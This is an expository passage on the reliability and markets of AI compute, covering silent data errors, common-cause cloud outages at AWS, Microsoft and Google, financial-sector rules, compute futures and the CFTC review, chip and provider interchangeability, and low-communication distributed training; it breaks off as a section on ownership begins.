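Training can absorb many small errors, which limits the harm but also makes them hard to detect from the loss. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by up to 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5%, and later the effect was even harder to see. In a more extreme case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues list 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors on the 32,000-accelerator job. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, though some of the investigations took several days.

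The most thorough check is to do every calculation twice. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues reduced the overhead of this to between 3% and 14% by using idle time and comparing results that training calculates twice anyway, but they tested it on at most 32 accelerators. Google's Ironwood chips repeat only a random sample of some operations, when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that this does not slow the chips and has found defective ones that had passed every other test.

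## Common-cause failure: when shared systems fail together

Spare copies help only if they do not all fail at once. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components meant to back each other up, such as a flood in a building that houses both a server and its spare. In a system with good backups, such events cause almost all remaining downtime.

### What independence is worth

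Suppose a service runs in three availability zones of one region and needs only one of them. Each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. If the zones fail independently, all three are down together for 0.001³ of the time, or 0.03 seconds a year. If 5% of outages affect all three zones at once, the service is down for 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or 26 minutes a year, which is 50,000 times as long.

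More generally, let *q* be the share of time that each zone is down, β the share of that downtime common to all zones, and *n* the number of zones. The service is then down for about

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

of the time. Reliability engineers, who developed this model for nuclear power stations, call β the beta factor.

| Zones | Downtime a year if independent | Downtime a year if 5% of outages are shared |
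|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 2 | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 3 | 0.03 seconds | 26 minutes |
| 4 | 0.00003 seconds | 26 minutes |

With shared outages, adding a third zone cuts downtime by less than half a minute a year, and adding a fourth makes no noticeable difference. Halving β would cut downtime by 13 minutes a year.

But β is hard to measure because outages that hit every zone are rare. If a typical outage lasts two hours, each zone has about four a year, and all three fail together about once every four and a half years. A provider would have an even chance of going three years without a shared outage, and could easily conclude that its zones were independent.

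### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began in software meant to keep a service reachable when machines fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how. DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Its address in the Northern Virginia region leads to a large and changing set of load balancers, so AWS automated the upkeep of its records in the domain name system. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, puts the plan into effect. For safety, three copies of the Enactor run independently in three zones. Two of them, here called A and B, collided:

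1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it to one address after another. It was unusually slow because it had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it to every address.
3. B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
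5. The clean-up deleted A's old plan although it was now in use. This emptied the address record and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

AWS had three Enactors so that the others could keep working if one failed. This fault could only happen with at least two Enactors, and the third could not serve as a backup because all three wrote to the same record. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

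From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the record at 2:25 a.m. By then the outage had also disrupted EC2, which rents out virtual machines. The system that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each one and keeps it current by checking the server every few minutes, and that check uses DynamoDB. The leases gradually expired during the outage, and EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

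When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew all the missing leases at once. There were so many that attempts expired before the system could finish them, and it had to queue them again. If it could handle 1,000 attempts a minute and each expired after five minutes, it could clear a queue of 5,000. In a queue of 50,000, every attempt after the first 5,000 would expire before its turn. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it, so engineers tried several remedies before limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system to empty the queues. The system had restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

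New machines could then start, but a backlog in another system left many of them without a network connection. These machines failed the load balancers' health checks, then passed once they were connected. The changing results overloaded the health-check system and triggered automatic failovers, which took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched the failovers off at 9:36 a.m. The region did not fully recover until 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after the outage began, although DynamoDB had been unreachable for less than three hours.

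Virtual machines that were already running kept running, so an AI model already loaded on one could still answer questions as long as it didn't need DynamoDB or extra machines.

Some of the damage spread to other regions. Redshift, a data analysis service, had a defect that made it look up certain users' permissions in Northern Virginia wherever the customer was. For about an hour and a half, those users could not run queries in any region. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because a system that holds account information sent it invalid responses. The site's designers had prepared only for that system to stop responding.

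CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the losses from the AWS outage at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. AWS is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

In Northern Virginia, the zones depended on one address record. At Microsoft a year later, a whole fleet of servers shared a defect, and automatic failover spread the problem from one server to the next.

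Early accounts differed on how long the outage lasted. Sunny's *Microsoft 365 Was Down for Hours* (2026) reported more than 13 hours, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 went down?* (2026) reported more than 30. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises Microsoft's final report, lists the outage as running from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, just under 24 hours. How badly it affected customers varied by region and time.

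In that report, dated 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traces the outage to a dormant defect in Windows on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. The load was heavy because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the meeting software Teams had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft writes that the servers would normally have coped with all three conditions together.

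*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) gives more detail from the preliminary report. An update in July introduced the defect, which caused lock contention, in which parts of a program wait for one another to release something they all need. Lock contention gets worse on processors with more cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. Almost 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service when the trouble began. Microsoft attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before in the preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in the final one.

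When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers, which had the same defect. An invented example shows why this was so damaging. Suppose 100 servers normally run at 60% of capacity, and the defect stops any server that exceeds 80%. With 14 servers out, the others run at 70%. A 15% rise in traffic then takes them just above 80%. All 86 would keep working without the defect, but because of it, one stops. The remaining 85 then run at 81%, and each further loss raises the load on the rest. Once 80 servers are out, the other 20 face more than three times the traffic they can handle.

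More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive within two hours. Restarting them did not help at first, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists a failed containment system as another cause. Microsoft usually introduces changes gradually and can reverse them, but these precautions did little against a defect more than three months old. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update to restore the old code.

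The only AI service named in Microsoft's report is Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that many users could not reach Copilot. According to Sunny, Copilot still worked but had lost access to the emails, calendars and files that make it useful. An AI assistant can therefore be unusable even when the accelerators that run its model are working normally. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected, but gives no details. The outage may have affected their office software rather than their models.

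Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), but some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired and went back to their senders. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery, so losing the gateways weakened a defence that customers might have thought was separate.

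### The Gulf, March 2026

In early March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and power supply, and that putting out fires caused water damage (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked because Amazon supported the American military.

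Six months later, on 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS also could not restore data kept only in Bahrain. The strikes there damaged several zones, and AWS conceded that this was more than even its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

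Zones in a region are vulnerable to the same war because they have to be close together. A database that keeps replicas in several zones confirms a change only after a message has gone to another zone and back. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of one another, so the distance adds at most about a millisecond. The distance between Bahrain and Frankfurt, about 4,400 km, would add at least 44 milliseconds. Most databases therefore wait only for replicas in their own region and copy the data to other regions afterwards, if the customer has asked and paid for that.

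Advertised figures for safe storage are of little use in judging the risk of common-cause failure. Amazon says it designed S3, its main storage service, to lose on average one object in 100 billion a year. That figure may be accurate for disks that wear out, but it cannot account for the chance of a war.

According to AWS, most customers have been able to restart in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. The strikes also show the advantage of a large provider, since a company whose only data centre had burned down would have had nowhere to restore its backups. But some customers may have had little choice about where to keep their data. AWS has one region in each of the two countries, so a second copy at AWS had to go abroad, which laws or contracts may forbid.

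An AI developer can copy a model to another site more easily than it can find spare accelerators there. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in 27 minutes. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI capacity is.

### A power failure in one zone

Google's London region had a more ordinary accident in October 2026. A fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of three zones, Haranas reports in the list of the year's outages. Google also blamed a misconfigured power controller, and the disruption lasted about six hours. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* describes a similar power interruption in January that affected a single zone of a Microsoft region in Washington state.

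The failure affected Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank, although a customer in London who could run everything in the other two zones should have noticed little. Some companies may have kept important programs in one zone to save money. Spanner, a Google database that normally keeps replicas in several zones, was also affected, which suggests that the zones were not fully separate.

### Are owned machines safer?

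Critics of the cloud argue that a company's own machines may fail more often, but they fail separately. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a data centre that is down 20 hours a year at random times. If they all move to one provider that is down only 5 hours a year, they all go down together, but every company is better off, and total downtime falls from 20,000 company-hours a year to 5,000.

Society as a whole may still be worse off. With separate data centres, two or three of the companies are down at any moment, and their customers can usually go to another shop, bank or hospital. With a shared provider, all the companies are down together for five hours a year, and customers have no alternative. If the harm grows with the square of the number of companies down at once, the shared provider causes about 76 times as much harm a year as the separate data centres. If the harm is proportional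 to the number of companies down, it causes a quarter as much. The better choice therefore depends on whether people have an alternative during an outage, which differs a lot between services such as music streaming and payments.

Defenders of the cloud can reply that machines that organisations own can also fail together, because they run the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them on their owners' premises. In early 2021 attackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in the version of Exchange that companies run themselves. Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs, was not vulnerable. The defect behind the November 2026 outage, by contrast, was in a configuration that only Exchange Online used.

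Large cloud providers probably have fewer outages per customer than companies that run their own data centres, because they have engineers on duty at all hours and more spare machines. Data on outage rates do not confirm this, and the size of the difference is unknown. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, the share of data-centre operators who had had an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024, but the surveys cover operators of many kinds and count a short fault in one company's server room the same as the loss of a cloud region. Companies also seldom publish failures in their own data centres, whereas a large cloud outage is in the news within minutes.

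### Service credits

After an outage, a cloud customer normally gets a service credit, which is a discount on the provider's bill. Microsoft's credits for business customers are 25%, 50% or 100% of a service's monthly fee, depending on whether monthly availability falls below 99.9%, 99% or 95%. November has 720 hours, so a customer without email for the whole 23 hours and 50 minutes had 96.7% availability and could claim half the fee. A full refund would have required an outage of more than 36 hours.

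Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, writes that the outage affected his email for nearly 18 hours. That would mean 97.5% uptime for the month and a credit of half the fee. The credit depends on how many minutes users lose, so the same incident can bring customers different amounts.

According to Office Watch, customers get nothing unless an administrator files a claim by the end of the following month, even when Microsoft has publicly admitted the outage. The claim has to include the times, the number and location of affected users, and what the customer did to fix the problem. For Exchange Online, only failures to send or receive email in the web version of Outlook count, not trouble with the desktop or phone apps.

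Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage credits* (2026) estimates that a small business often gets only a few dollars in credit for an outage. If a company pays $10 a month for each of 20 employees' email, a 50% credit is worth $100. If each employee lost a working day worth $200, the company lost $4,000, and the credit covers 2.5% of that. Larger estimates of outage losses are common but rough. Haranas cites an average of $1.85 million an hour for a serious outage, from a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 57% of operators said that their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000.

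Credits therefore work as a price reduction, not as insurance. They give the provider some reason to avoid outages, though the risk of losing customers probably matters more. Contracts also usually exclude events outside the provider's control, such as war, so customers in the Gulf may have had no right even to a credit. Electricity suppliers' liability for blackouts is usually limited too, but governments set reliability standards for the grid, and financial regulators have begun to do something similar for the cloud.

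### Rules for suppliers to finance

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their technology suppliers, to plan how they would leave an important one, and to assess the risk of relying too heavily on any of them. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

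One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial companies to stop using the service.

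The United Kingdom has a similar system. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them. Under rules in force since January 2025, a critical supplier must report serious incidents, map what its services depend on, and regularly test whether it could continue through a severe but plausible disruption. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

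The European last resort is hard to use because if hundreds of banks had to leave AWS at the same time, they could suffer the kind of disruption the law is supposed to prevent. Mapping dependencies looks more useful. A good map would have shown that Redshift customers everywhere relied on Northern Virginia, though probably not that two Enactors could collide, which Amazon's own engineers had missed.

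### A second region or a second provider

Customers can also protect themselves by running a service in more than one place. The table gives a rough judgement of how much this would have helped in each case.

| Precaution | AWS, Northern Virginia | Microsoft 365 | AWS, Bahrain | Google, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several zones in one region | No | No | No | Mostly |
| A second region of the same provider | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
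| A second provider | Yes | Yes, with a separate email system | Yes, if far enough away | Yes |

A full backup is expensive because the remaining machines must carry the whole load when one provider fails. With two providers, a customer needs twice its usual capacity. With *n* providers that share the work equally, it needs *n*/(*n* − 1) times its usual capacity, which is 150% for three and 133% for four. For a service that needs 10,000 H100s, a complete second set at $2.95 an hour each would cost about $258 million a year.

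It is much cheaper to keep only a copy of the data at the second provider and rent machines there after a failure, but this relies on the provider having spare capacity when many other customers want it too. That may work for ordinary virtual machines. It would not have worked for accelerators in the spring of 2026, because ordinary hourly capacity was sold out even without a failure.

Using two providers can make a service less reliable. If a company keeps its database with one and uses an AI model run by the other, the service needs both to work. If each provider is available 99.9% of the time, the service is available 99.8% of the time. Even complete copies of the service at both providers may share a telephone company, an electricity grid or a login service, and the software that switches between them can fail too. The company's programs also have to run equally well on both providers,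 and moving them is often difficult.

Anthropic runs Claude on machines from several providers, which should help if one provider fails. But this arrangement gives little protection against faults in the developer's own software, since a bad update can reach every server it uses, whoever owns them. Haranas's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026 includes a series of Claude outages in August and an outage of Google's Gemini.

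## Interchangeability: when one unit of computing can replace another

A provider might rent out H100 accelerators in both Virginia and Bahrain. An hour on either chip provides the same computation, so a customer who wants to test a small model on public data can take the cheaper one. Location matters more to other customers. The two places are about 11,000 km apart, so a program in Virginia waits at least 110 milliseconds for each reply from a chip in Bahrain. A contract may forbid a company from sending its data to one of the two countries. After the Iranian strikes of March 2026, AWS could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain.

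Two units are interchangeable, or fungible, if a buyer can swap one for the other without loss. The answer therefore depends on the buyer. It also depends on what is being swapped, because people who call computing interchangeable may mean any of four things:

- One machine can replace another of the same type.
- One type of chip can replace another.
- One provider can replace another.
- Many scattered machines can replace one large cluster.

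Any of these can be true while the others are false. A program written for Amazon's database DynamoDB doesn't depend on which of Amazon's servers it reaches, but it won't work with Google's databases until someone rewrites it.

### Futures on the rent of a chip

Exchanges have tried to trade computing, which is a good test of whether machines of the same type are interchangeable, because traders must agree on one price for machines they never see. In a futures contract, a buyer and a seller fix a price now for a later month. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gives the terms of two such contracts, one for the H100 and one for the newer B200, which the company planned to launch on 5 October 2026. Each covers one accelerator for 730 hours, the length of an average month, and traders could buy or sell up to 36 months ahead. They would settle the difference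 in cash rather than receive any computing.

*Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes who might use the contracts. A data-centre operator could sell them to lock in its rental income, and an AI developer could buy them to cap its costs. Suppose a developer will need 100 H100s next March and buys 100 contracts, or 73,000 hours, at $3 an hour. If the index is at $3.50 when the contracts end, the developer receives $36,500. If its own provider has also raised the price by 50 cents, the developer in effect pays $3 an hour. But if its provider has raised the price by a dollar, the contracts cover only half of the increase. Traders call this basis risk, and it is greater when the machines the developer rents are less interchangeable with those in the index.

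The mismatch can be large even for a single model of chip. Nvidia sells one version of the H100 that does 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and another, for ordinary server slots, that does 756 trillion and reads its memory 40% more slowly. *Compute as a Commodity*, an essay by the investor Variant, adds that one rented H100 may not equal another because of differences in region, networking hardware and contract length. The network matters a great deal to someone who rents thousands of accelerators for one training run, and hardly at all to someone who rents one. The provider's skill also matters for large clusters. When SemiAnalysis rated companies that rent out accelerators, it considered CoreWeave the only one outside the largest cloud companies with experience of reliably running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s.

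### How to put a price on an H100-hour

The contracts would settle against indices from the start-up Silicon Data. Silicon Data (2025) said at launch that its H100 index used 3.5 million prices from many rental platforms and standardised a wide range of configurations. Its competitors define the price differently. CF Benchmarks collects current on-demand prices from selected providers and marketplaces and leaves out the largest cloud companies. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes those companies and adds surveys of contract prices.

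These choices matter because prices for the same chip vary widely, from $2.74 to $5.97 for an H100-hour in the autumn of 2026. An average can also change just because the list of sellers does. If three providers charge $2, $3 and $7, the mean is $4. If the most expensive one sells out and stops quoting a price, the mean drops to $2.50, although no provider has cut its price and capacity has become scarcer. SemiAnalysis uses a weighted mean designed to resist such jumps.

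An index of on-demand prices is also weaker during a shortage. When on-demand capacity sold out in early 2026, the quoted price was for capacity that hardly anyone could get, and most spending was under private contracts.

### An hour that nobody can store

Computing also cannot be stored. Storage keeps the futures price of oil or copper close to today's price. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel, and a year's interest and storage cost $8. If someone offers to pay $85 for oil in a year, a trader can buy a barrel now, store it, deliver it then and make $7 without risk. Enough traders doing this push the futures price back towards $78. Traders cannot do the same with accelerator-hours, because an hour that passes unused cannot be delivered later.

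According to a working paper cited in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026), futures prices for compute reflect the rent traders expect plus a premium for risk, and long rental contracts set at most an upper limit on futures prices. Suppose a one-year lease costs $2.35 an hour and futures for the same twelve months average $3. A trader can sign the lease, sell the futures and sublet the accelerator at the market rate each month, earning about 65 cents an hour before costs. If futures are too cheap, traders can't do the reverse, because nobody can borrow accelerator-hours now and return them next year.

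Chips also go out of date. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) lists this among the main obstacles to futures on the chips themselves, since new generations arrive every 18 to 24 months. The objection is weaker for futures on rents, which can hold up longer than expected. H100 rents rose in early 2026, when the B200 was already on the market. Buyers also face the risk that the provider goes bankrupt before delivering the hours, so a promise of 1,000 H100-hours next year is worth less from a new start-up than from Microsoft. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) includes this risk in its prices.

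None of this rules out a market. Electricity is very hard to store in bulk, yet people have traded electricity futures since the 1990s, using contracts that name a place on the grid and often the hours of the day. A megawatt-hour in Texas cannot replace one in New York, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues contrasted computing with electricity because electrons are fungible. Electricity does have an advantage over computing, because within one place and hour it is the same whoever generated it.

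### The regulator's doubts

In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures trading in the United States, issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The CFTC's preliminary view was that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough for such contracts. It noted that most prices come from private deals and vary greatly between providers, regions and types of contract. It also asked whether a provider could manipulate an index by changing its posted price or by moving capacity on or off a marketplace that the index covers.

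An invented example shows why this worried people. Suppose that buying 50,000 H100-hours at a dollar above the market price raises an index by 10 cents. The buyer overpays by $50,000, but if they also hold 10,000 contracts, which cover 7.3 million hours, they gain $730,000 on those contracts.

Supporters think the benefits justify solving these problems. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said that America could not win the AI race without such a market, according to Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026). Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, argues in Kutler's *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (2026) that ways to manage the risk would make capital cheaper for AI. His argument is plausible because lenders accept accelerators as collateral and have no public forecast of what the machines will earn. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz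 warned the CFTC that trading might otherwise move to scattered platforms or abroad.

Among the critics, Andrawes Bahou of Compute Desk told the CFTC that indices based on short-term rentals would probably be manipulated, because these markets are small and it takes little money to move their prices. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, thought the futures were useful in principle but pointed out that related companies could trade with each other to fake demand. Kelly Littlepage, founder of the trading company OneChronos, said that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity."

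Most of these people have money at stake. DRW backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group (2026), and plans to trade the contracts that settle against its indices. Compute Desk publishes a competing index, which the exchange company Nodal wants to use for its own futures (*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026). OneChronos wants approval for a different kind of marketplace. Piskorski, who objects to the index but not to the idea, is the only critic with no obvious product to sell.

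The CFTC first extended its review of the contracts to 9 November (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026), so CME missed its October date. More than 100 responses had arrived by late October (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. The CFTC decided to extend the review by at least 60 days, according to the Financial Times, as cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). Trading can therefore start in early 2027 at the earliest.

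CME's condition seems inconsistent with its earlier complaint. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected in August to a long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar.

### One type of chip for another

CME's two contracts cover the H100 and the B200 separately. A more ambitious approach is to convert every chip into a common unit. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes one such unit, the Standardized Compute Unit, which Silicon Data and CME announced in May. One unit equals an hour of 16-bit arithmetic on an H100, and every other chip has a fixed conversion factor.

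No fixed conversion factor between chips is right for all work. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export limits, does 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the H100 but reads its memory about 20% faster. For training, which is mostly limited by arithmetic speed, an H20 is worth about a seventh of an H100. For writing answers to a few users at a time, which is limited by memory speed, an H20 can be worth slightly more than an H100. Market prices don't follow simple factors either. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, but in late November it cost 3.2 times as much to rent. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and it was scarcer.

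OneChronos proposes auctions that don't need a common unit of compute. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) describes how a customer could bid for a certain number of B200 hours or, at a slightly lower price, for a larger number of H100 hours. A computer would then find the best allocation for everyone. Each buyer would only need to know its own exchange rate between chips.

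Software is a bigger obstacle than speed. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, dates from 2007, and programs written in it run only on Nvidia's chips unless someone translates them. Most AI researchers use more general tools such as PyTorch or JAX, which can produce instructions for several kinds of chip. The resulting programs often run slowly, because the fastest programs rely on kernels, short routines that engineers tune to the memory and processors of a particular chip.

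Tuning matters even between two generations of chips from the same company. FlashAttention-2 is a widely used kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Engineers had tuned it for the A100, and on the H100 it reached only 35% of the chip's top speed. Shah and colleagues rewrote it in 2024 and reached up to 75%. Anyone who replaced A100s with H100s but kept the old kernel got only about half the attention speed the new chip could reach.

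One chip can replace another more easily for inference than for training. Inference needs fewer kinds of calculation, and a developer can test a finished model on the new chip before moving any users. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures, while still using Huawei's for inference. Anthropic uses GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, which shows that a developer with enough engineers can serve one model on three families of chip. The developer also has to maintain software for each family, and this was partly responsible for Anthropic's bugs in 2025.

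### Leaving a provider

Cloud providers have traditionally let customers bring data in for free and charged them to take it out. Amazon's list price starts at 9 cents a gigabyte and falls to 5 cents for large volumes, so moving a petabyte out costs about $54,000. A model with a trillion weights costs only $180 to move. But a company with a petabyte of video to process would save money by switching from H100s at $5.97 an hour to H100s at $2.95 only if the job needed more than about 18,000 accelerator-hours.

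Customers who use a provider's proprietary services usually find it harder to switch. A program in a container can run at any large provider with few changes. If it also uses one provider's database, message queue and access permissions system, engineers have to rewrite and test every part that uses them before the program can move, and staff have to learn the new provider's tools. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider in a year. Some of the rest were surely content to stay, but such a low figure suggests that moving is hard.

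The European Union addressed both problems in its Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge the customer no more than the move costs it, and after that it may not charge for the move at all. If a customer uses two providers side by side, a provider may still pass on the cost of transfers between them.

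Sellers of virtual machines must take reasonable steps to help customers who switch providers get equivalent results at the new one. Sellers of managed services and finished applications must instead offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped their fees for departing customers in early 2024, after the Data Act passed. But a law can't remove the work of rewriting programs for a new provider, because databases have different interfaces even when those interfaces are open. The Act also lets providers charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. For an AI developer that has reserved accelerators for four years, that penalty is a much stronger reason to stay than the price of moving its weights.

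### Sky computing

Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica and Scott Shenker suggested in *From Cloud Computing to Sky Computing* (2021) that software could make cloud providers interchangeable even if the providers did nothing. Their model was the internet, which joins many different networks so that users need not know which ones carry their data. In a "sky" of clouds, customers would describe a job to a broker, which would choose where to run it.

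Stoica's group built such a broker, SkyPilot. A user might ask for eight H100s and say where the data is. SkyPilot looks up which clouds and regions offer them and starts the job in the cheapest one, counting the cost of moving the data. If that region has no capacity, it tries the next one. SkyPilot relies on software that most clouds already run, such as Linux, containers and PyTorch, so it works best for jobs that use few proprietary services, as AI jobs often do.

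In 2025, Mao and colleagues measured the savings for inference with SkyServe, an extension that runs copies of a model on spot capacity in several regions and clouds. Different regions rarely run out of spot capacity at the same time, so the system can replace lost copies elsewhere and rent ordinary machines when it has to. It cost 43% less on average than using only ordinary machines. Much of that saving is the discount on spot capacity, but the ability to move between clouds makes the discount usable for a service that has to stay up.

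Large providers have little reason to help a broker, since it turns them into competing suppliers of the same thing. Smaller providers gain customers who would not otherwise have considered them. In a shortage, a broker is useful mainly for finding any available capacity, but it cannot find capacity that others have reserved.

### Scattered machines as one cluster

Ten thousand accelerators in ten cities can answer as many questions as ten thousand in one building, because each question needs only one machine or a few. Training a model across several sites can be much slower, because the sites have to exchange data. Suppose they train a model with 72 billion weights and exchange gradients of two bytes per weight after each step. The gradients total 144 gigabytes, which take 115 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits a second. If a step takes 20 seconds to calculate, the accelerators spend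 about 85% of their time waiting.

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, for example 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends this difference to the others.
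4. The sites average the differences and update the shared weights in that direction, adding some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. All sites start again from the new weights.

The sites now exchange data once every 500 steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of about 500. In the example, they calculate for 10,000 seconds and then wait for 115, wasting about 1% of the time. The sites' copies of the model may diverge while they train separately, making the average of the copies worse than any one of them. In the original tests, with eight sites and models of up to 400 million weights, the result was as good as with ordinary training. In 2025, Charles and colleagues tested models of up to 10 billion weights and found that any loss of quality from splitting the work shrank as the models grew.

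Two public runs tried the method over the ordinary internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The sites exchanged results every 100 steps and compressed each number from 32 bits to 8, which together cut traffic 400-fold. The accelerators spent 83% of the time on useful work, or 96% when all were in the United States. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that anyone could contribute. It scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens.

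That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because developers choose training text much better now than in 2023. Nobody has published results from training a model of this size both ways, so the loss in quality is unknown. The scale is also still modest. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, around an eightieth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

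The sites cannot be very small either, because each has to hold the whole model. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 72 billion weights needs 1.15 terabytes at each site, or at least 15 H100s joined by a fast local network. A trillion weights would take 200 H100s. With DiLoCo, several modest clusters can therefore replace a large one, but thousands of separate gaming computers still cannot.

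The largest developers have so far mostly taken a more expensive approach. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centres at once and kept them synchronised at every step. This works if a company owns enough fibre between its buildings.

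## Ownership and control: who can run, read or stop a computation

Google owns both the TPUs that train Gemini and the ones it rents to Anthropic, but Anthropic decides what its rented TPUs compute. Ownership of a machine consists of several powers, and a contract can divide them among different companies:

- *Title* is legal ownership. Whoever holds it can sell the machine or pledge it to a lender.
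- *Possession* is physical control of the room where the machine stands.
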